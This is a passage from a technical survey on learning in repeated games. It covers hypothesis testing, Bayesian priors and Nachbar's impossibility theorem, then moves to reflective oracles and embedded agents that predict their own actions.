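In *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006), players do not even form a hypothesis about their opponent. They look only at their own payoffs and need not know that anyone else is playing, yet their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium in any finite two-player game. *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) studies a newer variant of hypothesis testing in which players sometimes replace even hypotheses that have passed the test, though less often the better they are doing. Play converges to a set of approximate equilibria, and the rule favours some of these over others.

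None of this gives a player a reason to adopt such a rule. Schipper proves that if an uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every finite game, some player would want to deviate from it while the others follow it. A player can use the kind of pretence described earlier to earn, on average over all games, at least what she would get by committing to an action first and letting her opponent reply, which is strictly more than the equilibrium payoff. The exceptions he finds are games with little strategy in them, such as those in which one outcome is best for everybody.

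### A prior that anticipates the tests

Noguchi found a way to turn hypothesis testing into Bayesian learning. A deterministic forecasting rule is equivalent to a belief, so a player could start with a prior whose forecasts match a hypothesis tester's.

The draft in which Noguchi developed the construction describes such a player's forecasts in repeated cycles:

1. She forecasts with a temporary hypothesis, which sorts histories into finitely many classes and gives the opponent's action probabilities for each class. A class might contain all histories in which both players chose Heads in the last round.
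2. At intervals she compares the frequencies in each class with the hypothesis, and rejects it if any class with enough data is off by more than a set tolerance.
3. After a rejection, she watches the opponent for a fixed number of rounds and looks up the new hypothesis in a table that assigns one to every possible run of his moves.
4. She moves from the old hypothesis to the new one gradually, so that at most times her best response to her prior is close to her best response to the current hypothesis.

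The table replaces Foster and Young's random draw. With four classes, two actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 hypotheses. The opponent's moves over 14 rounds have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences, enough to assign at least one to every hypothesis. The player uses these moves only as a source of randomness, not as evidence for the selected hypothesis.

Smoothing makes each player give every action some minimum probability, so any run of moves can occur. Sooner or later the players' tables give them hypotheses that match an equilibrium and each other. Wrong hypotheses keep failing, because the classes become finer over time and the tests use more data. The growing samples also make false rejections rarer so quickly that only finitely many occur. With probability one, the rejections therefore stop, and from then on each player's forecasts stay within ε of the other's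 actual probabilities. Foster and Young's players, by contrast, keep making occasional false rejections forever.

*Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium* (Noguchi, 2015) proves that for any ε above 0, there is a set of priors, one for each player, that leads play to an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability one. The same priors work for every finite stage game whose payoffs include the slight smoothing, and for every discount factor below 1. The players don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs or patience.

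### Which of Nachbar's conditions fails

Noguchi shows in the draft that for any prior, there is one of his own that learns to predict, to within ε, every opponent the original could learn to predict. His priors therefore do not avoid Nachbar's theorem by being narrow, and a player can have a prior of this kind for any learnable sets that satisfy the diversity condition.

Consistency fails because the smoothed best responses to these priors lie outside the sets, as Nachbar's theorem implies they must. The players still reach an approximate equilibrium. This is possible because learnability, as Nachbar defines it, covers many combinations of strategies that nobody plays. It requires player 1 to predict a given opponent whichever strategy she uses from her own set. Noguchi's player 1 can predict player 2's actual strategy when she plays her own actual strategy, though she might fail if she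 played a strategy from her set instead.

Fictitious play with approximate optimization already reached equilibrium without consistency in particular games. Noguchi's result covers all finite games.

This result relies on priors that nobody would hold except to obtain it, and the modeller must build the players' priors together. Each player's classes must eventually be fine enough to describe how the others respond to their own hypotheses, and the lengths of the players' cycles must stay roughly in proportion. The players must also agree on a method of learning before the first round. This is a weaker requirement than the agreement on a particular equilibrium that Nash equilibrium assumes.

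Convergence may also be extremely slow. If we know only that each player gives every action a probability of at least 0.01, the chance that both make one particular run of 14 moves could be as low as 10⁻⁵⁶, and the proof needs several such runs to occur. Actual play might converge much faster, but the proof gives no useful upper bound on the time it takes.

### Doing without a grain of truth

Other economists kept Kalai and Lehrer's approach and asked how far its grain-of-truth assumption could be weakened. Absolute continuity makes a player's forecasts accurate even about the infinite future. Noguchi (2015, *Theoretical Economics*) points out that this is more accuracy than players who discount the future can use. In 1994, Kalai and Lehrer proposed a weaker standard, weak merging, which requires accuracy only over any finite number of rounds ahead.

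Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky weakened it again. On their standard, forecasts must be accurate in a share of rounds that tends to one, and a prior can achieve this if it gives positive weight to strategies arbitrarily close to the opponent's, even if it gives none to his actual strategy. The earlier argument about forecast errors shows why. An error of size d adds at least 2d² on average to the logarithm of the ratio between the true and believed probabilities of what has happened. Suppose the prior gives weight α to strategies so close to the truth that using one of them instead adds at most c a round to this logarithm. After n rounds its average is at most ln(1/α) + cn, so the average squared error is at most

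c/2 + ln(1/α)/(2n).

For example, suppose a coin lands Heads 30 per cent of the time and a player starts out thinking every bias equally likely. The player gives biases between 0.29 and 0.31 a total weight α of 0.02, and c for this band is about 0.00024. After 10,000 rounds the average squared error is at most about 0.0003, so the typical error is under 0.02. A narrower band makes both c and α smaller, but for any fixed band the second term vanishes as n grows. Since the band can be as narrow as one likes, the average squared error tends to zero.

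Sandroni's 1998 condition allows forecasting errors that never vanish. As Norman describes it, a player's beliefs need only stay close, over the near future, to beliefs that converge to the truth. Suppose the opponent always plays Heads, but player 1 is certain that he plays Heads with probability 0.99 in each round. She gives probability zero to his playing Heads forever, so absolute continuity fails, and her forecast is off by 0.01 in every round. She still makes the right choice every time in matching pennies.

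These conditions do not resolve the conflict between learning and optimizing. Nachbar's later theorem uses Lehrer and Smorodinsky's standard of prediction, and players whose priors meet it can still have best responses that the other player never allowed for. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, shows that even under the stronger condition, play in Kalai and Lehrer's model may stay far from that of every exact equilibrium, though it comes to resemble an approximate one. The gap is in the distant future, which is why Norman's measure of distance discounts later play.

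### How often do two priors agree?

Miller and Sanchirico (1997) argue in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that conditions like these exclude nearly all cases. They imagine drawing two people at random from a population and showing them the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Each person starts with a prior and updates it correctly. Under a very broad definition of a random draw, the probability that the two have any chance of coming to agree even about the next digit is zero.

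In a simple case, each person's forecast after each possible history is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Whatever the right forecast is, the chance of coming within 0.1 of it is at most 0.2 in each round, and at most about 10⁻¹⁴ for twenty rounds in a row. Past observations don't improve the forecasts, because the forecasts after different histories are independent.

Real people are not like this. Suppose two people forecast digits by estimating frequencies, but one starts as if she had already seen one 1 and one 0, and the other as if he had seen ten 1s and two 0s. If 300 of the next 1,000 digits are 1s, their estimates of the chance that the following digit is a 1 will be 0.300 and 0.306, and they will keep getting closer. A population of such people falls outside even Miller and Sanchirico's broad definition, so their result does not show that actual priors rarely agree.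 It does show that updating by Bayes's rule contributes nothing to agreement unless the priors already share some view of which patterns tend to continue. Anyone who relies on Kalai and Lehrer's condition therefore has to defend it as a substantial assumption about people.

### Giving up the best response to a prior

Players can also stop best-responding to a prior. They can use calibrated forecasts, as described earlier, or become no-regret learners, whose average payoff only has to end up at least as high as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. Both kinds of player can succeed against any opponent if they randomize, but neither learns what the opponent will do next, and their methods guarantee only that play approaches weaker kinds of equilibrium than Nash's. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) observes that economists mostly study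 Bayesian learners, computer scientists mostly study no-regret learners, and the two groups measure success differently.

### What each route gives up

| Route | Premise dropped | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman | Players can learn every strategy in the set | Approximate equilibrium in some coordination games | Priors must fit each other; impatient players still fail in matching pennies |
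| Foster and Young (2003) | Bayes's rule, exact optimization | Close to equilibrium almost all of the time | Very long searches; players gain by deviating from the rule |
| Noguchi | Consistency, exact optimization | Approximate equilibrium in every slightly smoothed game | Priors built jointly for the purpose; no useful limit on the wait |
| Lehrer and Smorodinsky | Positive weight on the exact truth | Accurate forecasts in nearly every round | The prior must still cover strategies close to the truth |
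| No-regret learning | Best response to a prior | Good average payoffs against any opponent | No prediction of the next move |

Norman's approach suits games in which the players have a common interest in being predictable. In matching pennies, where each player wants to be unpredictable, the options are Foster and Young's random search and Noguchi's specially built priors. Both require players to accept small losses, and in both the players find the equilibrium largely by chance and then recognize that it fits the data.

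## Reflective oracles: a rich class that contains its own best responses

The players in the previous section come near equilibrium by giving something up, such as exact optimization, Bayes's rule or the ability to learn a varied set of opponents. Leike and colleagues kept Bayesian players who optimize exactly, but let their programs consult an oracle. The resulting class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the players' best responses to beliefs over the class.

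Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the problem with halting oracles recurs for every deterministic oracle (one that always gives the same answer to the same question), however strong. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided the problem with the reflective oracle, which sometimes answers at random.

### What a reflective oracle answers

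A question to the oracle has the form "does this program, given this input, output 1 with a probability above p?", where p is a fraction. The program may toss coins and query the same oracle while it runs. If the program always stops, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

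Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must treat it as if it output 1 with some fixed probability q between 0.3 and 0.5, answering yes for every p below q and no for every p above. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every program gets probabilities that sum to 1, even if it sometimes runs forever.

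A player can find q by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. She asks the oracle whether q is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer. After ten questions she knows q to within 0.001. She never runs the program, so two players can use the oracle to predict each other. If they tried to do this by simulation, they would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating her.

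### A program that contradicts the oracle

A program can contain its own text, so it can query the oracle about its own output. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The table shows the consequence of each possible answer.

| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer the oracle should give |
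|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No, for certain |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | No, for certain |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes, for certain |
| 0 | 1 | Yes, for certain |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question yes with probability exactly 1/2.

The claim that an oracle can be consistent on all questions at once needs proof, because any set of answers determines how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers are permissible. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some set of answers is permissible given the behaviour it produces. Nash used a simpler version of the same theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

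### Breaking ties

Ties between actions can keep an ordinary program from playing an exact best response, as they did with AIXI. With the oracle, one question is enough. Scale the payoffs so that each action's value lies between 0 and 1, and write a program D that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (value of Heads − value of Tails + 1).

D can do this by generating a random number digit by digit while calculating this probability to more and more digits, until it can tell which is larger. The player asks whether D outputs 1 with probability above one half, and plays Heads if the answer is yes and Tails if it is no.

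If Heads is worth 0.62 and Tails 0.60, D outputs 1 with probability 0.51, so the oracle answers yes. It would answer yes with certainty even if Heads were better by only a billionth. If the two are worth the same, it may answer either way, and both actions are optimal. A player with more than two actions compares the best one so far with each of the others in turn.

The player always gets an optimal action but never learns whether there was a tie. The oracle therefore gives less information than a halting oracle would. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can test for halting whichever reflective oracle it is given. One reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program with such a test could calculate that oracle's answer to a question about the program itself and then do the opposite with certainty.

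### The class and its mixture

The class of strategies that programs can carry out with access to a given reflective oracle contains every computable strategy, since a program doesn't have to use the oracle. Unlike the computable strategies alone, the whole class can be listed by a program, because the oracle turns every program into a strategy, even one that runs forever.

A player can therefore give every strategy in the class a positive weight. This belief is equivalent to a single strategy, which the class must also contain so that a program can best-respond to it. This is difficult for a prior like Solomonoff's, whose weights a program can only approach from below. Each forecast is then a ratio of two numbers that a program can only approach from below, which was also the obstacle for joint AIXI.

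Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that contains its own source code. Q approximates the numerator from below and computes the denominator, the probability of the history so far, by querying the oracle about Q's own forecasts in earlier rounds. This isn't circular, because those forecasts depend only on shorter histories. The oracle then assigns any leftover probability. The resulting strategy, ζ (zeta), dominates the class, meaning that if a strategy has a weight of 0.01, ζ gives every course of play at least 0.01 times the probability that strategy gives it. Kalai and Lehrer's argument about prediction requires only this dominance.

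Suppose two players know the game, its payoffs are computable, and each believes the other is playing ζ. Each has a best response in the class, so each player's belief gives positive weight to what the other actually does. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomizing close to 50:50.

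An opponent who tries to do the opposite of every forecast cannot defeat ζ indefinitely. Within the class, this opponent is a program that queries the oracle on whether ζ gives Left a probability above one half, and plays Right if so and Left otherwise. Whenever the forecast is not one half, the program is certain to play the side with the lower forecast probability. ζ gives the program positive weight. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ζ's expected total prediction loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the program's strategy by at most 100 bits. Each round with a forecast other than one half adds more than one bit to this excess, so the expected number of such rounds is below 100. From some round on, the forecast is therefore exactly one half, and the oracle answers the query at random, with probabilities that approach one half.

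The original version of this opponent always played Left when the forecast was exactly one half. No program with this oracle can play that strategy, because it would have to distinguish one half from a number very slightly above it.

### What the later version corrected

The 2016 paper was mainly about players who don't know what game they are playing. It stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result follows for known repeated games, but did not prove this or construct the class of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the paper's three authors, do both. They conclude that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem.

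They also correct the claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. A player only needs a belief that gives the others' strategies some weight. Their oracle works for any finite number of actions, while the earlier one handled two. The new oracle also has less freedom to randomize. In the example of the program that sometimes gets stuck, the 2016 definition let the oracle randomize for any p between 0.3 and 0.5, while the new one allows this only at the point q.

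### Why Nachbar's theorem does not apply

According to Nachbar, strategy sets for matching pennies can't be learnable, consistent and diverse at once. The reflective class is learnable, because a player whose belief is ζ learns to predict every strategy in it, and it is consistent, because it contains exact best responses. It also satisfies the caution and symmetry part of diversity, since a program with its output relabelled is still a program. But it fails the other part, which requires every randomizing strategy to have a pure strategy near it.

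Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy with no such neighbour. List all the programs in order. In round n, the strategy asks the oracle whether the n-th program, after the history so far, would play Heads with a probability above one half. It plays Tails if the answer is yes and Heads if it is no. Suppose the list began like this:

| Program on the list | Its chance of Heads in that round | New strategy's chance of Heads |
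|---|---|---|
| 1. Always Heads | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Always Tails | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Heads with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4. The new strategy itself | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For any pure strategy in the class, some program, say the k-th, carries it out. In round k the pure strategy plays one side for certain, so the new strategy plays the other side for certain and gives the pure strategy's action probability zero. So no pure strategy in the class is a neighbour, however small the required probability ξ, and the class also violates the weaker requirement in Nachbar's 1997 article.

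A strategy built this way could not be on the list of computable strategies in the earlier argument, but it is on the list here. When it reaches its own entry, it becomes the program that tries to contradict the oracle, so it tosses a fair coin.

Nachbar's argument still applies to the pure strategies in the class. Each has an evil twin in the class, so in matching pennies none of them is a best response to ζ. The best responses in the class all randomize after some histories by following the oracle's random answers to ties.

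Optimization alone doesn't explain why players would use strategies in this class. Every belief also has a pure best response, such as one that plays Heads whenever there is a tie, but these lie outside the class. A player who used one would expect to do equally well, yet her opponent would have given her strategy no weight. To play a strategy he can learn, she must also use the oracle to break ties, much as the players in Nachbar's 1997 article slightly preferred conventional strategies.

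Losing this condition seems less serious than losing caution or symmetry would be. Nachbar justified it on the grounds that a randomizing strategy usually has a simpler pattern underneath, but the new strategy has none. Its pure neighbours exist mathematically, but no program can carry them out, even with the oracle, so a player who leaves them out is not overlooking a trivial variation on something she could have learned.

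### Does this answer Foster and Young?

Foster and Young's players have payoffs drawn from a continuous range, so with probability one they are never exactly indifferent and never randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and gives every strategy positive weight, so it cannot include payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle decides how to complete the programs that run forever, which gives it enough influence on the mixture to make two actions exactly equal in value.

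The second reply follows from their convergence theorem, though they don't work through an example. The earlier example can illustrate it, where player 2's tastes make him indifferent only if he expects Heads with probability exactly 0.6. Both players care only about the present round, and neither knows the other's payoffs.

Since each player gives weight to the other's strategy, both players' forecasts become accurate. In a game like matching pennies, that is possible only if both players randomize. Player 2's forecast of Heads must therefore be exactly 0.6 from some round on, and player 1's actual probability of playing Heads must approach 0.6. Player 1 is indifferent between Heads and Tails, and the oracle's random answers to her question have the right odds. She isn't trying to make player 2 indifferent and doesn't know what odds would do so.

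This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem. For players who care only about the present, their argument allows exceptions at countably many payoff ratios for any given beliefs. There are also only countably many computable ratios, and the reflective class provides beliefs under which all of them can be exceptions. If nature draws the payoffs from a continuous range, the ratios are incomputable with probability one. The players' exact best responses then need not be in the class, and by Foster and Young's theorem at least one player fails to learn.

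The first reply therefore drops one of the theorem's assumptions, as Young had already noted was possible for countable sets of payoffs. But that assumption would matter little to a real player. If a win is worth about 1 to her, she could round her payoffs to nine decimal places and best-respond to the rounded figures. Her strategy would then be in the class, and she would lose at most about a billionth per round.

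The second reply does more, because the players here begin with a belief over every computable strategy and still reach the right odds, even when those odds depend on payoffs they don't know. The fair-coin players who escaped Foster and Young's theorem by ignoring small gains were certain of 50:50 from the start. The model doesn't explain how players would come to have an oracle whose answers already fit the behaviour of everyone who consults it.

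### One oracle for everyone

All the players must consult the same reflective oracle, because different reflective oracles can disagree about programs that never stop. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, since an oracle can assign any output to a program that never stops. An opponent with his own oracle could therefore play anything. He could even do the opposite of every forecast, like the original opponent, and no random answers would prevent it.

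Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Players who share an oracle still do not see each other's coin tosses, because the oracle randomizes afresh for each question. The assumption matters when the opponent is also an ideal reasoner, which is the case the oracle was meant to handle. It does not matter for predicting an opponent who uses no oracle, because every computable strategy is in the class.

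No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, the program that contradicts the oracle could calculate the answer about itself and do the opposite with certainty. Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, by a search that works in stages:

1. Put all possible questions in a list.
2. At stage k, consider the first k questions, with each chance of answering yes rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
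3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, and reject any set of answers that the results already contradict.
4. Extend a surviving set to stage k + 1, and go back a stage if no extension survives.

Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the search eventually stops revising its choice at any given stage, but nobody can tell when it has. Stage 3 has 9³ = 729 candidates, and stage 10 has about 10³⁰. Two players who stopped the search at different points could also get different answers, so they would no longer share an oracle.

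A player can still learn something about an opponent outside her class. Kusum considers sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits may follow no computable rule. But Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even this repetition, for the same reason that joint AIXI can fail to learn that its reward copies its action.

A predictor with a reflective oracle does learn the rule for the even bits. Kusum compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. A program with the oracle can compute these forecasts, so the hybrid is in the class and has some weight, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The predictor and the hybrid make the same forecasts on odd bits, so the predictor's total loss on even bits is at most 100. It can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most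 100 times, whatever the odd bits are. Kusum does not study games, but a player could use the same method to learn the regular part of an opponent's play even if she cannot predict the rest.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Kusum also constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. Earlier, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) designed an oracle that answers questions only about a predictor. The predictor is a Bayesian mixture over programs that may consult the oracle. They call it a reflective universal inductor and prove that one exists.

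Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign the missing probability of programs that run forever to any output. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever contributes only those two probabilities to the mixture, as in Solomonoff's original predictor. However, all the agents must share a prior as well as an oracle. Each agent can also query the oracle only a limited number of times before each action, so it can plan only a fixed number of rounds ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning.

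These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose an agent expects the other to cooperate with probability c if the agent itself cooperates, and with probability d if it defects. Cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 4d + (1 − d) = 1 + 3d, so the agent cooperates if c exceeds d by more than one third. Two copies of the same program that are certain to choose alike have c = 1 and d = 0, so they cooperate. Standard game theory assumes that players choose simultaneously and independently, so c equals d and both defect.

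Choosing the action that would be the best news is called evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, evaluates an action only by its effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent best-responds to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium. A grain of truth still makes the agents' predictions accurate, but Kalai and Lehrer's step from prediction to Nash equilibrium also requires each player to treat the opponent's current move as independent of her own.

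Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring simple worlds encourages agents to see such connections. A world with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes roughly 1,000 bits to describe, while a world with two unrelated programs of that length takes roughly 2,000. A Solomonoff prior therefore gives the first world about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the second.

An agent that predicts its own actions may also fail to trust itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives joint AIXI a reflective oracle, which puts the agent's own policy inside its hypothesis class and restores the usual guarantee of learning. But the agent chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. In one example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning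 0. If the agent thinks it has only a 40 per cent chance of choosing to swim, jumping in has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts nearly optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken. He leaves games between copies of the agent for later work. Meulemans and colleagues face a similar problem, because the condition that would rule out such cases fails for Solomonoff mixtures. They instead prove convergence for agents that plan further ahead over time, so that each agent has planned more and more of its future actions.
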